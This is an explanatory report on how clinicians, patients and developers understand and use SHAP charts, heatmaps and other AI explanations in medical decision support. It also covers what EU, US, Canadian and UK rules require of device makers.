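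Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that predicts when a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. Its model calculates the risk from seven laboratory values, and a SHAP chart shows how far each value raised or lowered that risk. Several interviewees found the axis labels and units unclear, and one cardiologist admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. The researchers counted seven of the 15 as confused about the chart at some point. A brief explanation cleared up the confusion about the axis, and few of them asked for more detail.

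Percentages in an explanation can be ambiguous. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) used QCancer, a regression tool that estimates cancer risk from symptoms and risk factors. For one fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, QCancer put her risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach at 31.9%. Readers of the text explanation were told that difficulty swallowing had increased this risk by 30.793%, which could mean either percentage points or a relative increase.

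The figure for her difficulty swallowing is in percentage points. If she could swallow normally and nothing else changed, QCancer would calculate her risk as about 1.1% instead of 31.9%. But a reader could just as easily take the figure for a relative increase and conclude that her risk would still be about 24.4% without the symptom. British guidelines recommend referral for suspected cancer from a risk of 3%, so her referral depends on this one symptom under the correct reading, but she would need one anyway under the other.

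*A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that estimates the probability that a patient with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control the muscles, has a low quality of life. The first version explained its estimates with a force plot, which shows the features that raise the probability and those that lower it along a single axis. The researchers surveyed the 28 staff of a Dublin clinic, and the eight who replied showed some uncertainty about what the output meant. To make the explanation clearer, the team switched to a bar chart, added a sentence about each feature, and referred to a higher or lower "risk" instead of "probability". The survey covered only the first version, so it doesn't show whether the changes helped.

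### Features the clinician does not use

Clear labels don't help readers who don't work with the things they name. Cachexia is a potentially fatal wasting syndrome in which patients lose muscle and sometimes fat. Doctors can currently recognise it only after the wasting has begun. A group of European institutions is developing a neural network to detect it earlier in people with lung cancer, using PET/CT scans, which combine an X-ray picture of the body with a map of how much sugar its tissues take up.

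Between 2022 and 2024, interviewers showed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany a SHAP chart for an imaginary patient and asked whether it would help them notice an error by the system. The features were measurements that software had taken from the scan, including measurements of the pancreas, the fat around the torso and the iliopsoas, a hip muscle. Seven said they were familiar with the features, five with some of them, and one with none. When questioned further, several knew little more than the names. One of the seven could connect only the fat under the skin with cachexia.

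The interviewers then asked the clinicians whether the chart let them judge if the system's conclusion was valid. Ten said no, two said yes, and one did not comment. Both who said yes worked in nuclear medicine, the specialty that reads PET scans. None of the ten clinicians from other fields, who included oncologists, palliative care specialists and a lung specialist, thought they could. These clinicians see the patients and have to justify a treatment to them, which was one of the reasons they gave for wanting an explanation.

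Seven of the 13 clinicians had called an explanation essential before they saw the SHAP chart. When asked what it should contain, they most often wanted the features that went into the decision, which is what a SHAP chart provides. Developers who only ask clinicians what they want could therefore build something that those clinicians cannot use.

The nuclear medicine department could check the chart and pass on its verdict, but one of its specialists expected that colleagues would mostly read only the conclusion of a report, so the explanation would probably not reach them. This would also leave the decision about early cachexia to doctors who do not treat it.

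The study used a small convenience sample, and interviewees saw only one mock-up of an unfinished tool. Some may have claimed to know features because they felt they were being tested, in which case true familiarity was even lower. The result also depends heavily on the model's inputs, since some are familiar to any family doctor, such as difficulty swallowing. Haas and colleagues recruited only people who routinely interpreted the seven laboratory values in their model, which may explain much of why those interviewees coped better with the same kind of chart.

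### Missing normal ranges and trends

A laboratory report usually prints a result next to its normal range. A SHAP chart instead compares the patient with the reference patients, so the length of a bar does not show whether the value is normal. One of the heart failure nurses said that the chart would be complete if it included normal ranges.

Clinicians also wanted the patient's history, which the scores left out. A cardiologist in the same study said that for several laboratory values, the trend matters more than any single result. Another said that he could learn little from a risk of 83% on its own, but that he would call the patient immediately if it had risen tenfold.

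Suppose two patients both have a creatinine of 150 µmol/L today. One has had that value for years, and the other had 80 last week. The second patient's kidneys may be failing and need attention now. A model that uses only today's value gives both patients the same prediction and the same score for creatinine. The prototype's model worked this way because its developers had trained it on individual test results. They could easily print last week's value on the chart, but the model did not use the change since then to make its prediction.

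Clinicians outside cardiology also want to see trends. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. Ten of the 14 wanted it to show useful data such as physiological trends instead of routine figures. One nurse pointed out that everyone already knows longer stays bring more complications, so listing length of stay among the reasons for an alert adds little.

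### Importance read as cause

Röber and colleagues warn that people often assume explanations describe causes. SHAP scores describe the model, not the disease, but that is easy to forget in practice. One cardiologist told Haas and colleagues that he would consider the chart when dosing medication and look into problems such as anaemia or iron deficiency.

A low haemoglobin value is reason enough to look for the cause, with or without a chart, but adjusting a dose to the length of a bar in the chart would be a mistake. The interviewees expected NT-proBNP, a protein fragment that the heart releases under strain, to matter most to the prediction. It is a good predictor because it reflects that strain, but doctors treat the heart, not the fragment. The cardiologist may well have understood all this, and the interviews did not test how often clinicians act on the mistaken reading.

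### Scores that suggest no action

Even a reader who avoids the causal mistake may not know what to do next. The ALS tool's three features are the patient's age at onset, how well the patient breathes when lying flat, and whether the main caregiver had a job before taking on the care. For one example patient, the tool returned a probability of 0.33, and the caregiver's earlier employment had the largest effect on that result. The clinic cannot change the caregiver's past employment or the patient's age at onset. Antoniadi and colleagues intend the tool to help staff tailor their support, but the chart doesn't show what support would help this patient.

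Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a review of health professionals' views, likewise found two studies whose participants wanted to understand the output and had no interest in the model itself. One clinician in the cachexia interviews called an explanation merely nice to have, because it would not affect the choice of intervention.

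In the heart failure interviews, by contrast, 12 of the 15 participants said something positive about how they could use the SHAP chart, and some could imagine showing it to patients and colleagues. A chart may well be convenient for such conversations even if it is not enough to decide what to do. Three of the 15 also said something negative about using the chart, and nobody observed a conversation with a patient.

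### Felt and tested understanding

People may misjudge how well they understand a chart, so Rago and colleagues measured perceived and actual understanding separately. They ran the same online experiment with 94 members of the public, who stood in for patients, and 69 medical students at British universities, who stood in for clinicians.

The study compared SHAP with occlusion, a simpler method whose scores can be explained in one sentence: a feature's score is the change in the prediction when that feature alone is returned to its reference value. In the original pneumonia example, removing the fever from a patient with both findings lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.40, so fever has an occlusion score of 0.40, compared with a SHAP score of 0.30.

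The drawback is that the scores no longer add up to the findings' combined effect. In the pneumonia example, the scores of 0.40 and 0.50 sum to 0.90, but the two findings together raised the output by only 0.70. For the woman with difficulty swallowing, the six scores shown sum to about 108 percentage points, while her total risk is 31.9%, so anyone who reads each percentage as a share of her risk has misunderstood the explanation.

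Each participant judged four fictitious patients, two with a SHAP chart and two with an occlusion explanation. Half saw the occlusion scores as a chart and half as a list of sentences. Participants named the most important feature and rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation. On a new page, they then had to pick the correct description of a feature's percentage from four options. One of the wrong options was the slice-of-the-risk reading. Rago and colleagues report the results of this last task as odds, which the table converts into approximate percentages.

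| Measure | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Named the top feature correctly at least 3 times out of 4 | 72% | 86% |
| Felt understanding, SHAP chart (0–10) | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Felt understanding, occlusion chart (0–10) | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Felt understanding, occlusion text (0–10) | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| Chose the right meaning, SHAP (guessing gives 25%) | 32% | 24% |
| Chose the right meaning, occlusion (guessing gives 25%) | 24% | 39% |

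Most people could find the longest bar, and on average they rated their understanding somewhat above the middle of the scale. But most could not pick out what the numbers meant, even though a correct description had appeared with the explanation on the previous page. Only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and only for occlusion. The two methods did not differ reliably in either group.

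How well people felt they understood the explanations had more to do with format. Both groups rated the occlusion text higher than the SHAP chart, and the difference was statistically significant. When both methods were shown as charts, occlusion's advantage was not significant in either group. Trust was less consistent. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, whereas the students trusted the occlusion chart more.

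The experiments do not show that people understand text better, because the researchers pooled the two occlusion formats in the test of meaning and so have no separate result for text. They also did not test SHAP in words, because they saw no way to describe it in text both faithfully and comprehensibly. The experiments therefore cannot fully separate the effect of simpler scores from the effect of sentences.

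The test may also have been too hard, as Rago and colleagues acknowledge. A student might make good use of a chart after choosing the wrong definition, just as a person can use a thermometer without being able to define temperature. But someone who believes that difficulty swallowing accounts for a fixed share of the woman's risk will misjudge how far the risk would fall without it. The students were 22 years old on average, and experienced doctors might do better.

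### Whether liking shows understanding

Clinicians say fairly consistently that they want explanations. Seven of the eight respondents in the ALS clinic said they would not use a system without them. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), nurses and physicians rated explanations as important before they had seen any, and seeing several types did not change their ratings significantly.

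Many also like SHAP. Of the 15 professionals whom Haas and colleagues interviewed, 12 ranked it first, ahead of a table of counterfactual scenarios and a short rule based on two laboratory values. Interviewees praised the chart's bars, colours and quick overview, and 14 of the 15 said something positive about how it helped them understand the prediction. Eight had no experience of AI at work, so the group did not consist only of AI enthusiasts. These results are evidence against the claim that clinicians generally find such charts unreadable.

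The study is weaker evidence that the participants understood the SHAP chart. None of the interview questions had a right answer, and everyone saw the same example patient. Two senior cardiologists had checked the case and its explanations for plausibility. Ten of the 15 participants said the chart agreed with their own clinical experience. People like reading a chart that confirms what they already think, but the study could not show whether these participants would have noticed a misleading one.

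Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, came closer to testing this. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine, each reviewed the cases of ten real COVID-19 patients for whom a model had predicted either admission or care at home. For each patient, they saw three explanations side by side: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that a method called AraucanaXAI had fitted to similar cases, and a Bayesian network, which is a separate model that represents the findings and the outcome as linked probabilities.

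SHAP was the overall favourite, but less clearly in emergency medicine. The infectious disease specialists preferred it in 72% of their reviews. The emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the tree in 36%, and one said the tree resembled the flowcharts they have in their heads. Two clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and both averaged 17 seconds on the SHAP chart and more than 30 on the tree. How easy an explanation is to understand also seems to depend a good deal on the reader. When pairs of clinicians rated the same explanations for the same patients, their ratings did not reach even moderate agreement for any of the three methods.

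The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Out of every 100 predictions, they accepted 86, of which at most 50 were correct, so they accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. The clinicians found the explanations understandable and helpful, but the explanations evidently did not enable them to pick out the errors.

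The study's design may make the figure look worse than it is. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, which may not have been the best one. Many of the wrong predictions concerned borderline patients. The clinicians also saw five correct predictions before any wrong ones, which gave them reason to trust the model. And because all three explanations appeared together and there was no comparison group without explanations, the clinicians' agreement cannot be attributed to SHAP.

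Even so, ratings remain the usual measure. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians rated SHAP explanations on seven questions, with average scores from 3.60 to 4.60. The paper rightly cautions that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

Findings for medical images are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, found 33 studies that measured whether clinicians could comprehend an explanation, and 25 reported a positive effect. Typical measures included clarity ratings and usability questionnaires. One study in the review tested clinicians' comprehension of six kinds of output and found that what they understood often differed from what they believed they had understood. In another, radiologists had difficulty interpreting the heatmaps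 for prostate lesions.

### Too simple to believe

The 11 Dutch clinicians Röber and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer feature-importance scores to counterfactual explanations and a set of rules. They could take in the scores at a glance, and one said you wouldn't need to be a professional to understand them. Two acknowledged they might prefer the scores because they were already familiar with them.

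The same simplicity made some of them suspicious. One wondered whether it could really be that simple, and another found the scores almost "not believable" for decisions that depend on many factors. Röber and colleagues see two risks. Confirmation bias may lead clinicians who already expected the prediction to accept a simple chart too readily, and experienced clinicians may ignore the chart altogether because they think nobody would need AI if the reasons were so simple.

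Only a couple of people voiced this doubt, in half-hour interviews about a toy example, but it is well founded because SHAP scores do hide interactions between features. However, a general suspicion applies equally to correct and incorrect predictions, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to reject.

About half of the interviewees said, without being asked, that they wanted background on the model, such as what data it was trained on and how its developers had validated it. Some also wanted to see how certain the model was. Information about the training data could help a doctor notice when a patient is unlike those the model learned from. A certainty score is less dependable, since the heart-attack network reported 97% confidence even in its false alarm.

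### When two explanations conflict

Different methods often give different explanations for the same prediction. To see how clinicians react, Rahman and colleagues showed their 14 interviewees two patient cases from the intensive care tool, with the three main factors according to each of two methods. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, while the other did not list it. For the second, both methods listed it but ranked it differently.

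Most of the interviewees were not troubled, as long as the alert was accurate. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Three said that different explanations could still lead to the same clinical decision, much as different pieces of evidence can support one diagnosis. Three warned that ambiguous factors might confuse people. One senior doctor made both points, and thought that information out of context could alone make a doctor less certain.

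Their calm is reasonable for an intensive care alert, which prompts staff to look at a patient. Of the 14, 12 said that an explanation should prompt a review and that they would weigh it against everything else they knew. A wrong factor on the screen does little harm if they are going to the bedside anyway. A dermatologist deciding on a biopsy, however, has already examined the mole. If two heatmaps highlight different parts of it, the dermatologist has no further examination of this kind to resolve the disagreement.

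Every alert in the study's scenarios was correct, so the results don't show how people would respond to conflicting explanations of a false alarm. This is a serious gap because clinicians on a ward don't know in advance whether an alert is accurate, and a conflict between explanations might be most useful as a warning when the alert is wrong. Rahman and colleagues chose correct alerts to see whether people would reject a good prediction because of a poor explanation.

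Some comments suggest that clinicians might choose between two explanations by how well each matches their view of the case. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because it fitted his, and 12 of the 14 participants said that agreement with their own thinking builds trust. People who choose this way will pick the more plausible explanation, which may be the less faithful of the two.

### What training and better charts can change

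Better design should solve the simplest problems. Designers can label a chart's unit, describe the reference patient, and print each value next to its normal range and the previous results. Haas and colleagues also recommend plain-language legends and short tutorials. In their interviews, a few words of explanation were enough to make the axis readable.

Written instructions alone look less promising. In the QCancer experiments, the right description was directly above the chart, but most participants still failed to recognise it a page later. None of them had practised on other cases and learned where they went wrong, so training that included this might achieve more. It could also teach clinicians not to assume that a factor with a high importance score causes the disease. Röber and colleagues note that medical degrees in the Netherlands include no compulsory classes on AI.

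Other problems come from the model's inputs or the scoring method, not the chart. An oncologist could learn to interpret the iliopsoas measurements that a model uses to detect cachexia, but would be learning part of another specialty. The developers could instead build the model from features that oncologists already use, though it might then detect cachexia less well. If a model receives only today's blood values, its explanation cannot include a score for a trend. Doctors can learn that SHAP hides interactions, but they still cannot tell from the scores whether a particular patient's fever matters by itself or only together with low oxygen.

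A doctor who reads a chart correctly may also still miss that the prediction is wrong, as the heart-attack network's false alarm illustrates.

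## Why developers produce explanations their users cannot read, and what the rules require

Software developers or data scientists usually design the explanations that clinicians and patients receive. Developers mostly know the scoring tools from debugging their own models, and few have learned to write for a nurse or a patient. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 people on a graduate course in building machine-learning software to design such explanations, and tested whether a written policy would improve them.

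### The design task and the policies

The participants had to explain an imaginary low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. Nurses or volunteers would photograph patients' eyes at mobile clinics or in their homes, and a neural network would grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Each participant received a trained network and a public set of eye images, to which the researchers had added invented ages and genders. The participants then designed web pages with a global explanation of the device, like a nurse's handbook, and an individual explanation of a single result, like a patient handout. The task was meant to take about eight hours.

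Before starting, the participants had 160 minutes of lectures, two readings and an 80-minute lab on explanation methods. The teaching briefly covered the needs of different readers but was mostly about tools such as LIME and Anchors. Anchors searches for parts of the input that almost guarantee the prediction. Of the participants, 63% had worked, interned or done research as data scientists, and 51% as software engineers.

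In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 124 participants into six groups. Three groups received a one-sentence policy from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It asked for plain-language documentation, notice that an automated system was in use, the name of whoever was responsible, and clear explanations of outcomes. The other three received the same sentence plus a detailed list, which added evidence of accuracy, the system's limitations, the personal data used, a way to report harm, and an eighth-grade reading level (age 13 to 14) for untrained users. Within each set of three, one group read that the policy was meant to help people and AI work together, another read that it was meant to preserve people's dignity, and the third read no stated purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades.

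The second experiment, held in another semester, had 70 participants. All of them received the detailed list, and this time their grades depended on following it. The researchers also specified that the handbook was for nurses and volunteers and the handout was for patients. In the first experiment, participants could choose the audiences themselves.

### What the participants produced

Nearly all the individual explanations in the first experiment (98%) marked regions on the eye image. Anchors was the most common tool, at 63%, followed by LIME at 19% and SHAP at 8%. More than half of the global explanations reported a confusion matrix (a table of correct and incorrect predictions for each grade) or Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance). Only about half described what the model was for. The second experiment produced similar explanations.

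Nahar and colleagues identified four ways in which the explanations failed their readers. An explanation could fail in several ways at once.

| Failure | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Even experts could not interpret it | A printed list of SHAP values for the top row of pixels | 7% of individual and 12% of global explanations |
| It required machine-learning expertise | Highlighted regions with no description of what they meant | 88% of all solutions |
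| It required medical expertise | "Microaneurysms" in a patient's handout, without a definition | 22% of individual explanations |
| It ignored how people would use the device | A result with no advice on what to do next | 66% of solutions |

The researchers did not count medical terms as a failure in the global explanations, because nurses would know them. The last failure was sometimes subtle. Some handbooks reported accuracy separately for different groups of patients. A developer would have known what to do with these figures, but the handbooks included no instruction for nurses to take more care with the groups for which the model worked badly.

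A few participants did much better. In their handbooks, they described performance in terms of false positives and false negatives, and showed where a nurse should question the result. One participant's handout named the disease, with a warning that it could cause blindness and an instruction to see an eye specialist urgently. But the clinicians Nahar and colleagues had spoken to wanted far less than even the best handouts contained. Developers had put most of their effort into the highlighted image, which these clinicians would rather have left out, or replaced with reference pictures of the disease at each stage, than explain to patients.

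### What grading changed

The length and purpose of the policy made little difference in the first experiment. Participants in every group tended to report accuracy, even though only the detailed policy required it. They rarely named the responsible organisation, which both versions required. They seem to have written what they already knew how to write. Many also claimed to have complied with the policy when they plainly had not.

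Grading increased compliance with most of the requirements, including those on limitations and on reporting harm, but compliance with some remained low. Only 20% of participants in the second experiment reported which personal data the system had used, and 47% gave a usable way to report misuse or harm. Others invited users to report problems without telling them where.

In the second experiment, more of the explanations, especially the handbooks, took account of how people would use the device, because participants had to write about harms and how to limit them. Still, 24% of handbooks and 79% of patient handouts failed to do so. The share of individual explanations that required machine-learning expertise barely changed, from 88% in the first experiment to 86% in the second.

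Almost everyone failed the reading-level requirement. Only four individual explanations passed, and no participant passed with both explanations. The researchers measured this with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

This measure is crude. The summary in the handout that told the patient to see a specialist has 41 words in three sentences and about 74 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 13.7 + 11.8 × 1.80 − 15.59, or about 11. Nahar and colleagues present it as a good example, but on its own it would fail their requirement. Long words such as "retinopathy" raise the score even if the patient has heard them from her doctor for years. The high failure rate therefore shows that the participants did not meet the standard, but not how many patients would have been confused.

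In their reflections, nearly all the participants said they found it hard to write clearly. One thought that engineers should spend more time on systems and less on documentation. The participants rarely mentioned the harder problem of finding out what a nurse or patient would want to know. Nahar and colleagues conclude that participants failed to see that these readers' needs differed from their own.

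### How far the result reaches

The participants were students doing homework. Nahar and colleagues regard them as representative of early-career developers, and note that recent teaching on explanations may have prepared them better than most practitioners. But a company developing a medical device would normally have clinicians to consult, and often designers and regulatory specialists. The participants had none of these and were taught nothing about the disease. The experiments are good evidence about what developers do when they have only a policy and a set of tools, but much weaker evidence about the explanations in certified products.

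The researchers judged for themselves what nurses and patients would understand, and had no nurse or patient read the explanations. They acknowledge that their backgrounds may have made them too critical. They did prepare well, interviewing regulators, medical professionals and patients, and attending diabetes conferences over two years. Two raters independently coded 40 explanations and agreed almost perfectly, with kappa values of at least 0.83. This shows that they applied the same criteria, but both could still be wrong about what would confuse patients. Their judgement is plausible, though, because readers did poorly when Rago and colleagues tested whether they knew what the scores meant.

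The design also limits what the experiments can show about policy. Every group had at least the short policy, so nobody knows what the participants would have written without one. Only 67 people had the short policy and 57 the detailed one, so for a requirement that about half of them met, a difference in compliance would have to be roughly 25 percentage points to show up reliably. The second experiment changed the audience instructions as well as the grading, and compared different semesters, so grading may not account for all of the improvement. But compliance did not rise for naming the responsible organisation, the one requirement that the researchers had dropped from the second policy, which suggests that grading mattered.

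Even so, a highlighted photograph without a caption would puzzle most patients, whatever the policy required. Many participants thought they had met the general demand for clear explanations, which should worry regulators who hope that such a demand will produce them.

### What the EU AI Act asks of device makers

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. A diagnostic classifier is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside organisation called a notified body to assess it. Under current EU device rules, most software that informs a diagnosis needs this assessment, so the retinopathy device would almost certainly be high-risk.

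The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must inform the deployer, the organisation or professional who uses it. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that are clear and comprehensible to deployers, covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. The article does not require any information to be readable by patients, and it requires information that helps explain the output only "where applicable". A provider could therefore comply without giving a reason for each prediction, provided that clinicians could interpret the output in some other way.

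The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to deliver the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to overreliance and override it. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods", which could include heatmaps and SHAP charts. But if clinicians misread the chart, the provider has not enabled them to interpret the output correctly, even if the chart is faithful to the model.

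These duties are worded much like the policies in the experiments. They specify the result the provider must achieve and leave the method open. Their qualifications ("as appropriate and proportionate") also allow argument about whether a given explanation is good enough.

The Act also requires AI training, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from ensuring sufficient AI literacy among staff to taking measures that support it. A hospital must take steps to help its clinicians understand the systems they use, but need not guarantee that any of them reaches a particular level of understanding.

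### Which date applies to medical devices

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for medical devices (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026) and to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance. The change gives manufacturers whose devices need a notified body a further 12 months, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026).

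A few medical systems may belong to both groups, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. For these, the Omnibus requires the provider to follow the assessment procedure in the product's own legislation, but it does not expressly state which date applies. A cautious manufacturer would prepare for December 2027.

Many devices will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a company sells the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. So a hospital could buy a new scanner in 2030 whose software was never subject to Articles 13 and 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but this will help patients in public hospitals only if those hospitals count as public authorities.

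The duties could also be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. It may then limit the corresponding duties in the Act, including those on transparency and oversight, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission also proposed amending the device regulations in December 2025. The medical technology chapter of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the proposal would lower the risk class of some software. Any software that no longer needed a notified body as a result would also stop being high-risk as a device. Parliament and the Council were still considering the proposal when Mondaq described it.

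### The patient's right to an explanation

The Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, but it rarely covers diagnosis. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets people ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of a decision that significantly affects them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. Someone whom an emergency triage system ranked as low priority might be able to use this right. A woman screened for retinopathy at a mobile clinic could not, because her device is classed as high-risk under medical device law rather than Annex III.

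Even where the right applies, it covers the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could probably satisfy it by telling the patient that software flagged the scan and a doctor reviewed it, and by explaining why the doctor agreed. This would be more useful to most patients than a SHAP chart, and the hospital could do it without knowing how the model worked.

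EU data protection law gives people a separate right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. This right seldom helps with a diagnosis either, because a doctor usually makes the decision. Patients still have any rights to information under their country's medical consent law.

### Guidance from the US, Canada and the UK

In June 2024, the device regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom (the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA) jointly published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices. The regulators ask manufacturers to consider who needs information, what they need and why, and when, where and how to provide it. The audience includes patients as well as clinicians. Manufacturers should communicate a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and its logic when that is available. The principles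 are not legally binding, but in them the regulators recommend human-centred design, which involves the intended users throughout development. This is close to what the participants in the retinopathy experiments failed to do.

The FDA went into more detail in nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The draft covers how to design transparent user interfaces and evaluate usability, and it suggests a short summary of the model called a model card.

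US law also gives some companies a reason to explain their software. Certain decision-support programs are exempt from regulation as medical devices if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, so the exemption would not cover the retinopathy device or any of the classifiers that doctors most often see explained by heatmaps.

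### Whether anyone must test explanations on their users

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 of the AI Act requires a provider to test an explanation on clinicians or patients. Article 9 comes closer because it requires testing to ensure that a system meets the high-risk requirements, which include enabling people to interpret the output correctly. A strict regulator could read this as requiring evidence from users, but the article does not prescribe that kind of test. Technical standards could settle whether providers need such evidence, and the Omnibus cites the standards' late arrival as one reason for the postponement.

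User testing has a longer history in medical device law. EU rules require manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors and to consider the knowledge and training of intended users. Many manufacturers follow the international usability standard IEC 62366-1, which calls for evaluating, with users, the parts of an interface where mistakes could cause harm. The FDA expects similar testing when use errors could cause serious harm. These tests should include an explanation if misreading it could lead to a missed referral.

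However, these tests assess whether the device as a whole can be used safely. A nurse could pass the test by referring every patient whom the retinopathy device graded 3 or 4, even if she ignored or completely misunderstood the highlighted image. None of the rules specifically requires the manufacturer to show that she understood the explanation or that it helped her notice a wrong grade.

Nahar and colleagues recommend that policymakers name concrete methods, such as user interviews and controlled experiments, and define what counts as adequate evidence of compliance. The definition matters because many companies will report success in good faith if they may assess their own explanations, as the participants did in the first experiment.

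## Whether scores and heatmaps make diagnosis safer

Researchers have been testing explanations on users for years, though regulators may not require companies to do so. Their studies measure different outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while making another worse. For example, doctors who are shown an explanation can become more accurate on average but notice fewer of the system's mistakes.

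### What the studies measure

Satisfaction is how much users like an explanation, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Trust is how willing users are to depend on the system. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the user's final diagnosis is correct. Appropriate reliance means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. An explanation that makes users trust all advice more will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance.

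As an invented example, suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases. Two similar groups of doctors review all the cases, one with heatmaps and one without.

| | Correct diagnoses when the system is right (80 cases) | Correct diagnoses when the system is wrong (20 cases) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Prediction with heatmap | 74 | 6 | 80 |

The doctors with heatmaps caught only 6 of the system's 20 errors, while those without them caught 12. If a study reported only overall accuracy, the heatmaps would look like a success.

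Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right. If q is the share of cases in which it is right, a is the doctors' accuracy in those cases and c is their accuracy in the rest, then

overall accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × c

In the example, the heatmaps raise a from 0.80 to 0.925 and lower c from 0.60 to 0.30, so they improve overall accuracy only if q × 0.125 > (1 − q) × 0.30, which requires q to be above about 0.71. If the system were right only half the time at another hospital with an unfamiliar scanner, the doctors there would be 70% accurate without heatmaps and 61% with them. Overall accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. If the heatmaps prevented ten false alarms but led doctors to miss six cancers, patients could be worse off even though more diagnoses were correct.

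DOTmed reports a similar but milder pattern from an experiment by Yi, Huang and colleagues, who gave physicians AI advice with either local or global explanations. When the advice was correct, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was incorrect, their accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. On these figures, local explanations would give higher average accuracy for any system that is right more than a quarter of the time. The 2.5-point difference on incorrect advice could easily be due to chance. It matters more that physicians got only about a quarter of those cases right with either kind of explanation. The figures do not show how they would have done without an explanation.

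### Small studies, mostly of opinions

Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 31 studies that tested explanations on clinicians and other users of decision-support software. The studies typically had fewer than 25 clinicians, and over 80% used post-hoc methods. In the survey's abstract, the 80% refers to methods that are also "model-agnostic", which means they work with any kind of model. However, the survey's table lists 28 studies of post-hoc methods, and only about 20 of these used a model-agnostic one. Grad-CAM, for instance, is not model-agnostic because it needs a neural network.

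A study with 24 clinicians can collect useful opinions, but it is too small to measure precisely how often they catch errors. Suppose researchers split the clinicians into two groups of 12 and show each clinician 20 cases, with the system wrong in four. Each group then makes only 48 judgements about wrong advice. If clinicians catch about half of the errors, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 20 percentage points either way. It would probably be wider in practice, because some clinicians are better than others and everyone sees the same four errors. Such a study could easily miss a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 35%.

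Gambetti and colleagues classify clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 of the studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. Several of the studies show, however, that a good opinion of explanations can have little effect on decisions. In one, LIME explanations of a patient's risk of a dangerous heart rhythm made clinicians more confident but didn't change their decisions. In another, with 63 clinicians, adding a written clinical explanation to a SHAP chart increased trust, satisfaction and acceptance, but these don't show whether a decision was right. Twelve radiographers who read X-rays of bones and joints preferred a plain yes or no to Grad-CAM heatmaps. The heatmaps often led them to disagree with the system.

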